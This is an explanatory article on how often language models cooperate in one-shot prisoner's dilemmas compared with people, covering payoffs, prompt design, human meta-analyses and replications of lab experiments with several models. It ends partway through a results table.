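# How often language models cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with people

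## The game and how a language model is made to play it

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher came up with the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of a prosecutor tempting two prisoners to confess (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997). In the one-shot version, the players choose once and never meet again.

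A player who cares only about personal earnings should defect in the one-shot game, but a large minority of people cooperate. Since 2023, researchers have given the same choice to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compared the answers with human data. They want to know whether models cooperate more often than people, and how much the rate varies between models and between versions of the same model. A third question is how far to trust the comparison, given that a person in a laboratory plays for money and a model completes a text.

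### Why defection pays

In the table below, the first number in each cell is the row player's points and the second is the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs in the table are T (temptation), 3, for defecting on a cooperator; R (reward), 2, for mutual cooperation; P (punishment), 1, for mutual defection; and S (sucker), 0, for cooperating with a defector. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Many experimenters also require 2R > T + S, so that two cooperators earn more in total than a defector and a cooperator. The table meets that condition too, since 2R is 4 and T + S is 3. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language models, uses the same payoffs.

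If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is therefore the dominant action, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does, and the row player can work this out without guessing the other's character or intelligence. The same reasoning applies to the column player, so both defect and earn 1 point each, though they would have earned 2 each if both had cooperated. Neither can fix this alone, because a player who switches to cooperation while the other still defects drops from 1 point to 0.

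The argument is only about points, and players may care about other things too. In this table, cooperating always lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. Someone who values the other's points more than half as much as their own will therefore prefer to cooperate, whatever the other player does. So a person who cooperates in a one-shot game has not necessarily misunderstood it. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) give the payoffs in their tables as amounts of money and make no claim about how money relates to what players want.

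### The cooperation index

Prisoner's dilemmas differ in how strongly their payoffs favour cooperation. The usual measure is the cooperation index, K = (R − P)/(T − S), which divides the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. K lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that the payoffs favour cooperation more. For the table above, K is (2 − 1)/(3 − 0) = 1/3. Gächter and colleagues credit the index to Rapoport's *A note on the "index of cooperation" for Prisoner's Dilemma* (1967), but Grinberg and Hristova trace it to a 1965 book by Rapoport and Albert Chammah.

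Multiplying every payoff by the same number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change K, so K is useful for comparing experiments that pay in yen, dollars or nothing. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024), in *Homo-Silicus*, gave models a game with payoffs of 3x, 2x, x and 0 yen, and K is 1/3 whether x is 100 or 400. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, used payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 from a human experiment, which make K 1/2.

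Gächter and colleagues pooled 24 average cooperation rates from their experiments with people and fitted a straight line relating cooperation to K. Its slope was 0.31, so an increase in K from 1/3 to 1/2 goes with roughly five more percentage points of cooperation. K explained only about a quarter of the variation, partly because very different games can have the same K. For example, K is 1/3 when the payoffs T, R, P and S are 6, 4, 2 and 0, and also when they are 6, 5, 3 and 0. But defecting on a cooperator gains 2 points in the first game and only 1 in the second, while cooperating with a defector loses 2 points in the first and 3 in the second.

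### Four games with one payoff table

Experimenters use the same payoff table for at least four different games, and results from one can easily end up being compared with results from another. For instance, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compares models' average cooperation rates over repeated rounds with a human average from one-shot games.

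In a **true one-shot game**, each player makes a single choice and the game ends. In the second main study by Gächter and colleagues, 1,609 online workers each played one such game. In a common and cheaper variant, each person plays several games in a row against other people and sees no results until the end. Because no one can respond in a later game to what a player did in an earlier one, the reasoning above still holds, although practice may change how people play.

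The first round of a repeated game looks the same as a one-shot game, but the dominance argument fails there because even a wholly selfish player can have a good reason to cooperate. Suppose that after every round there is a chance *d* of another round with the same partner, and that the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns 2 points a round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − *d*). Defecting from the start earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating does at least as well when *d* is 1/2 or more. Tewolde and colleagues set *d* at 0.8 in the repeated games of their benchmark, where cooperation is worth 10 points and defection 7.

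If both players know the number of rounds, that reason to cooperate disappears in theory. Both defect in the last round because no later round can be affected. Since the last round is then already settled, they also defect in the one before it, and so on back to the first (backward induction). Real players often ignore this reasoning until late in the game, and so do some models. Affonso stated the number of rounds in the prompt, ten for most games, and found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in the first round of the cooperation games and never in the tenth. The first-round figure is not the model's one-shot rate, because more rounds follow, and the tenth round is not a one-shot game either, because the players already have a history.

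**Stranger matching** gives players a new partner every round, which removes the prospect of reward or revenge from the same person. In the human data that Gao and Raffo use, the cooperation rate was 56.1 per cent with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing ones. Stranger matching is close to a one-shot game, but players usually learn the result of each round, and someone whom two strangers have exploited may treat the third differently. If new partners can look up a player's past choices, each choice also affects the player's reputation and can change how later partners treat them.

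In the **sequential prisoner's dilemma**, one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. David Hume described an example in the eighteenth century: two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart would each gain from the other's help, but both lose their harvests because neither trusts the other to return the favour. With the payoffs above, a selfish second player defects whether the first player cooperates (3 beats 2) or defects (1 beats 0). A first player who foresees this also defects. Cooperating on the first move therefore expresses trust, and cooperating in response returns it. An experiment with this game produces three cooperation rates, all distinct from the one-shot rate: one for the first move and one for the response to each possible first move.

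### From a prompt to a percentage

A person in an experiment reads instructions and presses a button. A language model receives a prompt, a piece of text, and produces more text. An invented example for the one-shot game might run:

> You and another participant, whom you will never meet, each pick G or V at the same time. If you both pick G, you each earn 2 points. If you both pick V, you each earn 1 point. If your picks differ, the one who picked V earns 3 points and the other earns nothing. You will do this once. Reply with a single letter.

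G is the cooperative action. An experimenter sends this text 200 times, each time in a fresh conversation. If 116 replies are G, 80 are V and 4 are something else, the cooperation rate is 116/196, or 59 per cent, with the 4 other replies excluded. Changing nearly any part of this procedure can change the rate.

Prompts differ in the aim and the identity they give the player. The invented prompt gives the player no aim. Tewolde and colleagues instruct each model to maximise its own total points. Defecting always earns more points in a one-shot game, so a model that defects is following the instruction, and its choice is weak evidence of how it would act without it. Polachek and colleagues ask the model to imagine being a Japanese college student in a study of decision-making, to match their human sample. Gao and Raffo combine the two approaches. Their prompt describes the player as a human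 with limited ability to compute the best strategy and tells it to choose only to maximise points.

The story around the payoffs also affects how often models cooperate. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), most models defected in the great majority of 490 prisoner's dilemmas that gave only the payoffs, but they cooperated more often in realistic scenarios.

The names of the actions also affect how models play. Calling them "Cooperate" and "Defect" signals which one is nicer and probably identifies the game as a textbook example. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated at or near 100 per cent of the time under those names, even when the experimenters changed the payoff values. When the actions were renamed Circle and Square, all four models produced an erratic mixture of choices. Letters can also bias the results. Models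 in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tended to choose A, even when it was listed second. Polachek and colleagues always used A for the generous choice, so a preference for the letter would have looked like generosity. To avoid this problem, Affonso draws the letters at random from six pairs and shuffles the order of the options. Studies of people need the same precaution. Gächter and colleagues randomised which action was labelled A, and in their one-game study most participants seemed to expect the other player to pick A regardless of the payoffs.

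The co-player may be a person, another model, a fixed rule or, as in the invented prompt, only a phrase, and that phrase can change the reasoning. Suppose a player believes that the other will make the same choice with probability *p*. Cooperating then earns 2*p* points on average and defecting earns 3 − 2*p*, so cooperating earns more when *p* is above 3/4. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since one player's choice does not cause the other's and defecting still earns more whatever the other does. The belief is plausible for a model whose co-player is a copy of itself. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that signals that the co-player was similar could lead models to cooperate, and that Gemini models switched from one action to the other more sharply when they reasoned longer.

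Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. A model builds its reply from tokens (words or fragments of words), computing a probability for every possible next token. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, rescales the results to add up to 1, and draws a token. Take a model that gives G, the cooperative answer, a probability of 0.6 and V 0.4. At temperature 1 it answers G 60 per cent of the time. At 0.5 the share is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69 per cent. At 0 the program always takes the likelier letter, so the same model cooperates 100 per cent of the time. Affonso used a temperature of 1.0, while Polachek and colleagues ran their prompts at the default setting and again at 0. The effect is harder to calculate for a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, because chance also enters at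 every step of the chain. Tewolde and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking the model to state a percentage for each action, which their software then uses to draw the move.

Researchers collect a sample by calling the model repeatedly, starting a new conversation each time. The model has no memory of the other conversations, so the calls are independent, unlike rounds within one conversation. Polachek and colleagues had each simulated subject play three games in a row, each with a different stake, and cooperation was highest in the first game, whatever its stake. Their 400 subjects per model are also 400 draws from a single system, which raises a separate statistical problem.

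Some replies contain no usable choice, and Polachek and colleagues dropped these from the count. For ChatGPT-4.0 at the smallest stake, 367 of 400 replies were valid and 31 of those were cooperative, a rate of 8.4 per cent. The rate would have been 7.8 per cent if all 33 excluded replies had been defections, and 16 per cent if all had been cooperative. Gao and Raffo instead repeated the prompt until the model returned a valid letter. This gave them a choice for every round, but their cooperation rates do not reflect how often a model failed to choose.

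## How often people cooperate

In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas played for money, the share of people who cooperate ranges from about a quarter to two thirds across experiments, depending on the payoffs, who the players are and how many games each of them plays. Whether a model that cooperates half the time is more cooperative than people can therefore depend on which experiment it is compared with.

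### Rates from single experiments

The cleanest human figures come from people who make one choice and then leave. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) gave 348 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, a single choice between options labelled A and B. They paired participants anonymously and paid them $7 for T, $2 for P and $1 for S in every session, changing only R. Cooperation rose from 23 per cent when R was $3 (K = 1/6) to 34 per cent at $4 (K = 1/3), 51 per cent at $5 (K = 1/2) and 60 per cent at $6 (K = 2/3). With an average of 87 people per game, each rate has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points.

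Defection was the dominant action in all four games, but the game with the lowest cooperation rate, where R is $3, fails the usual condition that 2R > T + S. Two cooperators earn $6 between them, while a defector and a cooperator earn $8, so players who wanted the highest total for the pair would want exactly one of them to defect.

Gächter and colleagues kept R at 500 units of experimental currency and varied the other payoffs to make eight games, all of which meet the condition. Students at the University of Nottingham and a group of workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played all eight. The larger group of online workers described earlier played one game each. Participants saw no results until they had made all their choices. Averaged over the eight games, the students cooperated 37 per cent of the time, the online workers who played all eight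 49 per cent, and those who played only one 55 per cent.

| Study and payoffs (T, R, P, S) | K | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Charness and colleagues: 7, 3, 2, 1 | 0.17 | 23% |
| Charness and colleagues: 7, 6, 2, 1 | 0.67 | 60% |
| Gächter and colleagues: 800, 500, 400, 180 | 0.16 | Students 28%; online workers 45% (eight games) and 56% (one game) |
| Gächter and colleagues: 600, 500, 200, 20 | 0.52 | Students 45%; online workers 60% (eight games) and 64% (one game) |

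In the third row, all three groups faced the same payoffs and read nearly the same instructions, yet the online workers who played once cooperated twice as often as the students. Matching K is therefore not enough to make two cooperation rates comparable. Rates can also be higher than any in the table. In a preliminary experiment by Gächter and colleagues, 62 people played 15 games with more varied payoffs, and cooperation ranged from 37 to 77 per cent.

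### Meta-analyses and the 37 per cent figure

David Sally's meta-analysis *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) pooled experiments from 1958 to 1992 and found an average cooperation rate a little below half. Many of those experiments repeated the game or let the players talk first, so the average is not a one-shot rate.

*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) is the meta-analysis closest to the one-shot question. It covers 96 prisoner's dilemmas with more than 3,500 participants, and combines published data with new experiments to find which payoff differences best explain cooperation. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed the data and reported that people played 73 of the games either once or with randomly changing partners. Seven of the 73 are not strict prisoner's dilemmas, because S equals or exceeds P, and another 30 fail the condition 2R > T + S. The remaining 36 games,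 about half, meet both conditions.

Affonso, whose 2026 study compares 25 language models, gives "approximately 37 per cent" as the human average for one-shot games and cites Mengel for it. Mengel's abstract reports no average. The number 0.370 does appear in Mengel's regression for the 73 games, which Gächter and colleagues reproduce, but there it is the constant:

Predicted cooperation rate = 0.370 − 0.255 × RISK + 0.003 × TEMPT + 0.291 × EFF

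RISK is (P − S)/P, the share of the mutual-defection payoff that a player loses by cooperating with a defector. TEMPT is (T − R)/T, the gain from defecting on a cooperator as a share of T. EFF is (R − P)/R, the gain from mutual cooperation as a share of R. The constant is the predicted cooperation rate when all three are zero, which cannot happen in a prisoner's dilemma. It would equal the average cooperation rate only if the other terms canceled out across the 73 games.

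They may well cancel out, and 37 per cent may be a correct average, but it would cover games with very different payoffs, half of which fail one of the usual conditions, and mix true one-shot games with stranger matching. Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma pays 5, 3, 1 and 0, so RISK is 1, TEMPT is 0.4 and EFF is 0.67. For those values the regression predicts 31 per cent, which is also rough because the three indices explain only about a third of the variation between games. The Nottingham students also averaged 37 per cent, so that figure is plausible for students playing several games without feedback, but it fits the online workers poorly.

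Later syntheses draw on *The Cooperation Databank* (Spadaro, Tiddi and colleagues, 2022), a collection of cooperation experiments coded in a machine-readable format so that researchers can run new meta-analyses on demand. Yuan and colleagues (2022) started from 3,026 of its records, as described in the *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* They kept experiments in which American participants played prisoner's dilemmas or public goods games with strangers. In a public goods game, members of a group decide how much to pay into a shared pot. After removing unreliable and duplicate records, they had 660 cooperation rates from 511 studies with 63,342 participants.

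Yuan and colleagues analyse each rate as log odds, the logarithm of the cooperation rate divided by the defection rate, which is 0 when cooperation is 50 per cent. They excluded seven extreme rates, between 93 and 97 per cent, and list how many standard deviations each lies above the mean. These distances imply a typical cooperation rate of about 50 per cent, with one standard deviation either side reaching roughly 30 and 70 per cent. The typical rate is higher than the Nottingham students' partly because the data include games with discussion or penalties for defectors, both of which are associated with more cooperation.

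Yuan and colleagues estimate that about 95 per cent of the variation reflects real differences between experimental conditions rather than sampling noise. Twelve predictors, including K, repetition, group size and communication, together explained only 11 per cent of the variation. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in the *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation*, used the same databank without restricting it to one country. They explained 13 per cent of the variation across 2,340 records of adults playing with strangers. So two human experiments can give very different cooperation rates even when they match on every feature the databank records.

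Average cooperation has also risen over the decades. American studies show an estimated rise of about nine percentage points between 1956 and 2017, for a rate near 50 per cent. In Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *People have become more cooperative in the last 60 years* (2022), Spadaro contrasts this rise with the common belief that individualism is growing. In *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (2024), Yuan, Wu and colleagues found a larger rise over a shorter period, using 302 cooperation rates from 254 studies run between 1999 and 2019. An average dominated by old experiments may therefore be a few points too low for comparison with people today.

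### What moves the human rate

**Payoffs.** People cooperate more when K is higher, but the size of the effect varies widely between sources. At cooperation rates near 50 per cent, raising K from 1/3 to 1/2 is associated with about two more percentage points of cooperation in the American synthesis and about four in the international one. In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, the same increase in K was associated with 17 more points. That experiment changed only one payoff, while a meta-analysis compares experiments that differ in dozens of other ways. Gächter and colleagues describe their slope of 0.31 as slightly lower than the 0.44 from the American synthesis, but the 0.44 is in log odds. Near a rate of 50 per cent, it corresponds to a slope of only 0.11, so their estimate is almost three times as steep.

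**Real or hypothetical money.** Language models earn nothing, so it matters whether people behave differently when the payoffs are imaginary. In Yuan and colleagues' American data, 478 of the cooperation rates come from games played for money and 47 from games with hypothetical payoffs, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. But the estimate is imprecise, and is compatible with paid players cooperating anywhere from two points less to nine points more than unpaid ones. Jin and colleagues also found no significant effect, though their estimate for players with changing partners was in the opposite direction, with slightly less cooperation in paid games. Both results come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could hide an effect of payment.

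Larger sums may affect cooperation more than the step from nothing to a few dollars, though the evidence that Polachek and colleagues review is mixed. In a 1968 experiment with 216 people, participants defected more often when the stakes were larger. On the American television show *Friend or Foe?*, the size of the prize had no important effect, but two analyses of the British show *Golden Balls* found less cooperation for bigger jackpots. Neither show is a strict prisoner's dilemma, because a contestant who faces a defector wins nothing whether they cooperate or defect.

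In the eight-game experiment, online workers cooperated more often than Nottingham students by 12 percentage points, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Gächter and colleagues link it to earlier findings that older people cooperate more than students. The meta-analyses by Yuan and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues found no significant difference between student and other samples, but the American comparison has 626 cooperation rates from students and only 34 from anyone else, so it could easily miss a moderate difference. The eight-game experiment is better evidence about its two subject pools because it used the same software and almost the same instructions for both, though it cannot separate the effect of age from those of country, income or experience with paid experiments. Mengel found no average difference between men and women. Women cooperated more than the average man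 when the risk of cooperating was low and less when it was high.

Practice can change people's choices even when they don't learn the results of their games. In the eight-game experiment, students cooperated less in later games although they had no feedback. Online workers who played once cooperated more than those who played eight games, by about six percentage points. That gap is hard to interpret because 24 per cent of the eight-game group dropped out, and those who stayed may not be typical.

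Playing several games also draws attention to whatever changes between them. In the eight-game experiment, a higher temptation to defect clearly reduced cooperation in both subject pools, but it had no significant effect among people who saw only one game. A language model that receives each game in a fresh conversation also sees only one game, so people who played once are the better comparison for it.

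Gächter and colleagues describe three earlier experiments in which people played a series of games against changing partners and saw the result after each one. In all three, these results also affected later choices. The effect of risk seems to persist despite this kind of learning, since Mengel reports in LSE Business Review that it did not weaken as players gained experience.

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had American college students play the same prisoner's dilemma under different names. About two thirds cooperated in the first round when it was called the Community Game, and about one third when it was called the Wall Street Game. More rounds followed, so neither figure is a one-shot rate, but the payoffs and the number of rounds were the same under both names. The players' reputations for being cooperative did not predict what they chose.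 The difference of about 30 percentage points is as large as the gap between most pairs of experiments discussed above. It is also a reason to treat framing effects in language models as similar in kind to those in people, though not necessarily in size.

### Why people cooperate when defection pays more

Many people give some weight to the other player's earnings. In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, cooperating with a cooperator cost a player $4 and gave the other $2 when R was $3, but it cost $1 and gave the other $5 when R was $6. Cooperation rose as helping became cheaper and more useful, although a purely selfish player would defect in every case. Among the Nottingham students, those who rated the co-player's chance of cooperating ten points higher were about six points more likely to cooperate themselves, after adjusting for the payoffs. Expecting cooperation gives no selfish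 reason to cooperate, so these students probably wanted to return cooperation and not exploit it. Some people may also choose first and adjust their beliefs to fit. Confusion explains some of the remaining cooperation. In the Nottingham experiment, 37 per cent of the students cooperated at least once in a riskier game while defecting in a safer one that was otherwise equivalent on the payoff indices. But they had to answer eight questions about the payoffs correctly before each choice, and their cooperation rate in each game was still between 28 and 49 per cent. Charness and colleagues also found more cooperation among people with higher cognitive skills, the opposite of what one would expect if most cooperators had misunderstood the game.

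### Choosing a human benchmark

Researchers often give language models payoffs with K between 1/3 and 1/2. In that range, experiments by Charness and colleagues and by Gächter and colleagues found human cooperation rates of 34 to 59 per cent. The low end comes from people at a university and the high end from online workers who played one game. A researcher who knows K but nothing else about the human sample should use the whole range and treat any model within it as similar to people. A model that cooperates 5 or 95 per cent of the time is outside any reasonable human benchmark.

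The human data behind the main comparisons with models vary just as much. They come from Japanese students paid in yen, from classroom players on the teaching platform MobLab, and from people who changed partners and cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time. For a fair comparison, researchers have to give the model the same payoffs, action names and story that the people had, as well as the same number of games, feedback between games and chance to talk. The subject pool and the form of payment are harder to reproduce, since a prompt can only describe them.

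A model can cooperate as often as people do on average and still behave differently. Of the Nottingham students, 25 per cent defected in all eight games, 8 per cent cooperated in all eight, and 67 per cent did some of each. A model that cooperated at random, with a 37 per cent chance in each game, would have the same average, but it would defect in all eight games only about 2 per cent of the time and would almost never cooperate in all eight.

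Whether a model is more or less cooperative than people can depend on which people it is compared with, even when the payoffs are identical. A model that cooperated 45 per cent of the time in the game that pays 800, 500, 400 and 180 would be 17 percentage points more cooperative than the Nottingham students, as cooperative as the online workers who played eight games, and 11 points less cooperative than the online workers who played once.

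## Laboratory experiments repeated with language models

The most direct way to compare a language model with people is to give it a prisoner's dilemma that people have already played. Brookins and DeBacker (2024), in *Playing games with GPT*, did something close to this with GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT in 2023, and reported that it cooperated about 65 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent for people. Two later teams each repeated a particular human experiment with language models. Some models cooperated more than the people in that experiment had, and others almost never cooperated.

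The nine models in these three studies date from 2023 to February 2025, and newer ones have replaced them all, so the results describe earlier models rather than current ones. Researchers still cite these results, and the GPT-3.5 figure in particular is often cited without the context of the original experiment.

### The 65 per cent figure

Brookins and DeBacker ran their games between 9 and 20 June 2023. They also had GPT-3.5 play the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. GPT-3.5 gave away more than people usually do. Some people keep the whole sum, but GPT-3.5 never did, according to *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024), a review of simulations built on language models. The review describes the prisoner's dilemma as one-shot and gives the model's average cooperation rate as 65.4 per cent. Brookins and DeBacker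 concluded from the two games that GPT-3.5 reproduces human tendencies towards fairness and cooperation, and shows both more strongly than people do.

Nobody can repeat the experiment exactly, because OpenAI kept updating GPT-3.5 under the same name. Brookins and DeBacker point readers to a snapshot of the model from 13 June 2023, but their runs began four days earlier, so at least some of those runs probably used an older version.

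The human figure is harder to trace than the model's. The review attributes the 37 per cent to a meta-analysis of experiments with people, which could be Mengel's, since Affonso cites it for the same number. But IDEAS, a database of economics research, does not list Mengel's paper among the references for *Playing games with GPT*. The only laboratory study of people playing the prisoner's dilemma on that list is "Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma", by Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel (2018). The list may well be incomplete, but if the 37 per cent comes from finitely repeated games, the comparison is between the model's rate in one-shot games and people's rate in repeated games.

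The 37 per cent average pools games with different payoffs, so it does not match the single payoff table given to GPT-3.5, even if all of those games were one-shot. The comparison also depends on which people are sampled. GPT-3.5 cooperated far more often than students usually do, but at practically the same rate as the online workers studied by Gächter and colleagues, 64 per cent of whom cooperated in a single game with K at 0.52. The model's rate was therefore near the top of the human range and not clearly outside it.

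The comparison has nevertheless become a standard reference. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, surveyed studies that compare models with people in strategic games and concluded that models cooperate more in prisoner's dilemmas. This comparison, 65 per cent for the model against 37 per cent for people, was the only point estimate for cooperation games that Teo could verify, and it came from the original paper's abstract. It is weak evidence for a general claim because it covers one model from June 2023 and one loosely matched human average.

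### Japanese students and their simulated counterparts

Polachek and colleagues avoided the problem of a pooled average by choosing one human experiment and copying its instructions. They chose the second of three studies in *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2016). In that study, 162 Japanese college students each played 30 games, with a new partner every time and without being told the results. In each game the student had 100, 200 or 400 yen and could keep the money or give it to the partner, who received double. Each student played ten games at each stake, in random order. Giving is the cooperative action, and K is 1/3 at every stake.

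The students cooperated in 45 per cent of games, and their individual rates varied widely. The standard deviation of those rates was 33 percentage points, compared with about 9 expected if every student had the same 45 per cent chance of cooperating in each of 30 games.

Cooperation fell steeply as the stakes rose, although experiments that give each person only one stake usually find little or no such effect. Yamagishi and colleagues explain the fall as "moral bargain hunting", meaning that people who like to think of themselves as good get that feeling by cooperating when it costs them least. A rival explanation is that people risk cooperating with strangers only when they have little to lose. To test it, the same team had 479 adults from the Tokyo area play several versions of the game, including one in which they already knew that their partner had cooperated. That version removed the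 risk, but the adults still cooperated less often at higher stakes.

In a third study, Yamagishi and colleagues gave 434 of the same adults a single game with 1,000 yen, in which they could pass on any part of the money in steps of 100. The cooperation rate was 31.9 per cent. Of these adults, 151 gave nothing, yet 71.5 per cent of that group had cooperated in the earlier study when the stake was 300 yen. Seeing several stakes in the earlier study seems to have made them more generous at the lowest one than their one-shot behaviour would suggest.

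For each model, Polachek and colleagues created 400 simulated subjects, who played three games instead of 30, one at each stake. The researchers explicitly stated the payoffs for every combination of choices, because models in earlier trials had failed to work them out from the description. They then repeated the experiment with the same payoffs but a second wording, which called giving "Strategy A" and keeping "Strategy B" and described the game more briefly. In both versions, they told the model not to explain its answer.

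| Players | 100 yen | 200 yen | 400 yen | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, first wording | 53% | 60% | 64% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, second wording | 49% | 58% | 47% | 51% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, first wording | 57% | 60% | 65% | 61% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, second wording | 56% | 58% | 60% | 58% |
| GPT-4, first wording | 8% | 9% | 7% | 8% |
| GPT-4, second wording | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

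The last column pools the counts for the three stakes. The 2024 version of the paper gives 79.78 per cent for GPT-3.5 at 200 yen under the second wording, but its counts are 217 cooperative answers out of 372, or 58 per cent. Using the printed percentage would create a false jump in GPT-3.5's cooperation at the middle stake.

GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro cooperated more often overall than the students, by 14 and 16 percentage points under the first wording. GPT-4 cooperated far less. The change of wording reduced its cooperative answers from 95 out of 1,157 to none out of 1,189. Polachek and colleagues call this effect minor, which is fair in percentage points, but GPT-4 stopped cooperating entirely. GPT-3.5's drop was mostly at 400 yen, where the rate fell by 17 points.

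The final version of the paper, published in December 2025, adds DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. It defected almost every time at all three stake levels, much as GPT-4 did.

None of the models reproduced the students' response to stakes. Yamagishi and colleagues show the rates for the separate stakes only in a graph, but the size of the fall follows roughly from a test that Polachek and colleagues ran on the data. The test divides the difference between two rates by its standard error:

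z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the cooperation rates at 100 and 400 yen, p is their average, and n is the number of choices at each stake (162 × 10 = 1,620). The standard error is about 0.017. The test gave a z of 22.76, so the difference must be a little under 40 percentage points. Polachek and colleagues note that the overall averages for GPT-3.5 and Gemini are close to the students' rate at 100 yen. Together, these figures imply that the students cooperated roughly 60 per cent of the time at 100 yen and 20 per cent at 400. Over the same range, cooperation rose by 11 points for GPT-3.5 and 8 points for Gemini under the first wording, and hardly changed for GPT-4.

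### Why the first game drew the most cooperation

The rise in cooperation with higher stakes in GPT-3.5 and Gemini probably had little to do with money and came instead from each game's place in the conversation. Polachek and colleagues presented the stakes in four orders: 100, 200, 400; 400, 200, 100; 200, 400, 100; and 100, 400, 200. In every order, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 75 to 85 per cent of first games and 20 to 30 per cent of third games. Gemini and GPT-4 also cooperated most in the first game and least in the third, while order had only a slight effect on DeepSeek-R1.

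When the stakes went up from game to game, GPT-3.5 cooperated less at higher stakes, like the students, but when the stakes went down, it cooperated more at higher stakes. A researcher who used only one order could therefore have reached either conclusion about the effect of stakes.

Averaging over the four orders does not remove the effect of order, because the orders are unbalanced. The 100-yen game comes first in two of them and third in the other two, while the 200-yen and 400-yen games each come first once, second twice and third once. If the stake has no effect and a model cooperates at rates *a*, *b* and *c* in its first, second and third games, its average rate is (*a* + *c*)/2 at 100 yen and (*a* + 2*b* + *c*)/4 at both higher stakes. For GPT-3.5, the middles of the reported ranges are 80 per cent for *a* and 25 per cent for *c*, which give 52.5 per cent at 100 yen, compared with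 an actual figure of 52.7 under the first wording. If *b* was around 70 per cent, which is a guess, the two higher stakes would both average about 61 per cent. The actual figures were 60 and 64, so order alone could produce nearly all of the apparent rise.

It is less clear why the rate fell. Each new game began with the statement that the player now had a different partner, so there was nobody to punish or reward, and the model had seen no results to learn from. But the conversation still included the earlier games and the model's own answers. A model that tends to vary its answers would drift towards defection after starting with cooperation, whatever the game was about. The Nottingham students in the experiment by Gächter and colleagues also cooperated less in later games without feedback, so a decline alone does not distinguish the model from people. The Japanese experiment, however,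 presented its 30 games in random order, so any such decline could not be mistaken for an effect of the stakes.

Only the first of the three games is close to a one-shot game, since its prompt describes a single decision and no game comes before it. GPT-3.5's cooperation rate in that game was about 80 per cent, not 59. The human experiments have no exact counterpart. The adults who made a single decision with 1,000 yen had a cooperation rate of 31.9 per cent, but they could give part of the money. In the earlier study, the same adults had cooperated 84.6 per cent of the time with 300 yen, in the first game they played, before the stakes rose. Yamagishi and colleagues ran the student experiment partly because the earlier study's fixed order left its results open to doubt.

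GPT-3.5's average cooperation rate across the games is near a plausible human rate only because the model was very cooperative in the first game and rather uncooperative in the third. A simulation that relied on this average would get the behaviour in each game wrong.

### One-round games in a longer session

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) repeated a 2005 experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó on how the prospect of further rounds affects cooperation. Most of the games lasted, or could last, several rounds, but two treatments had only one. In the first, players knew in advance that each match would last exactly one round. The second came from a set of treatments in which a dice roll determined whether there would be another round, with the chance set to zero in this case. The incentives are identical in both treatments, and defection is the dominant action.

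Players earned 65 points each if both cooperated and 35 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 100 and the cooperator earned 10. K is therefore (65 − 35)/(100 − 10), or 1/3, the same as in the Japanese experiment. Zheng and colleagues told each model that it was an undergraduate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with points worth half a cent each. The actions were labeled with neutral letters such as U and D. Unlike Polachek and colleagues, they asked the model to think and give a reason before choosing. The models played against one another and changed partners after every match, in a rotation that kept a choice in one match from affecting later partners.

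| Players | Exactly one round | Dice treatment with no chance of a second round |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10.3% | 9.2% |
| All six models | 16.1% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 3.1% |
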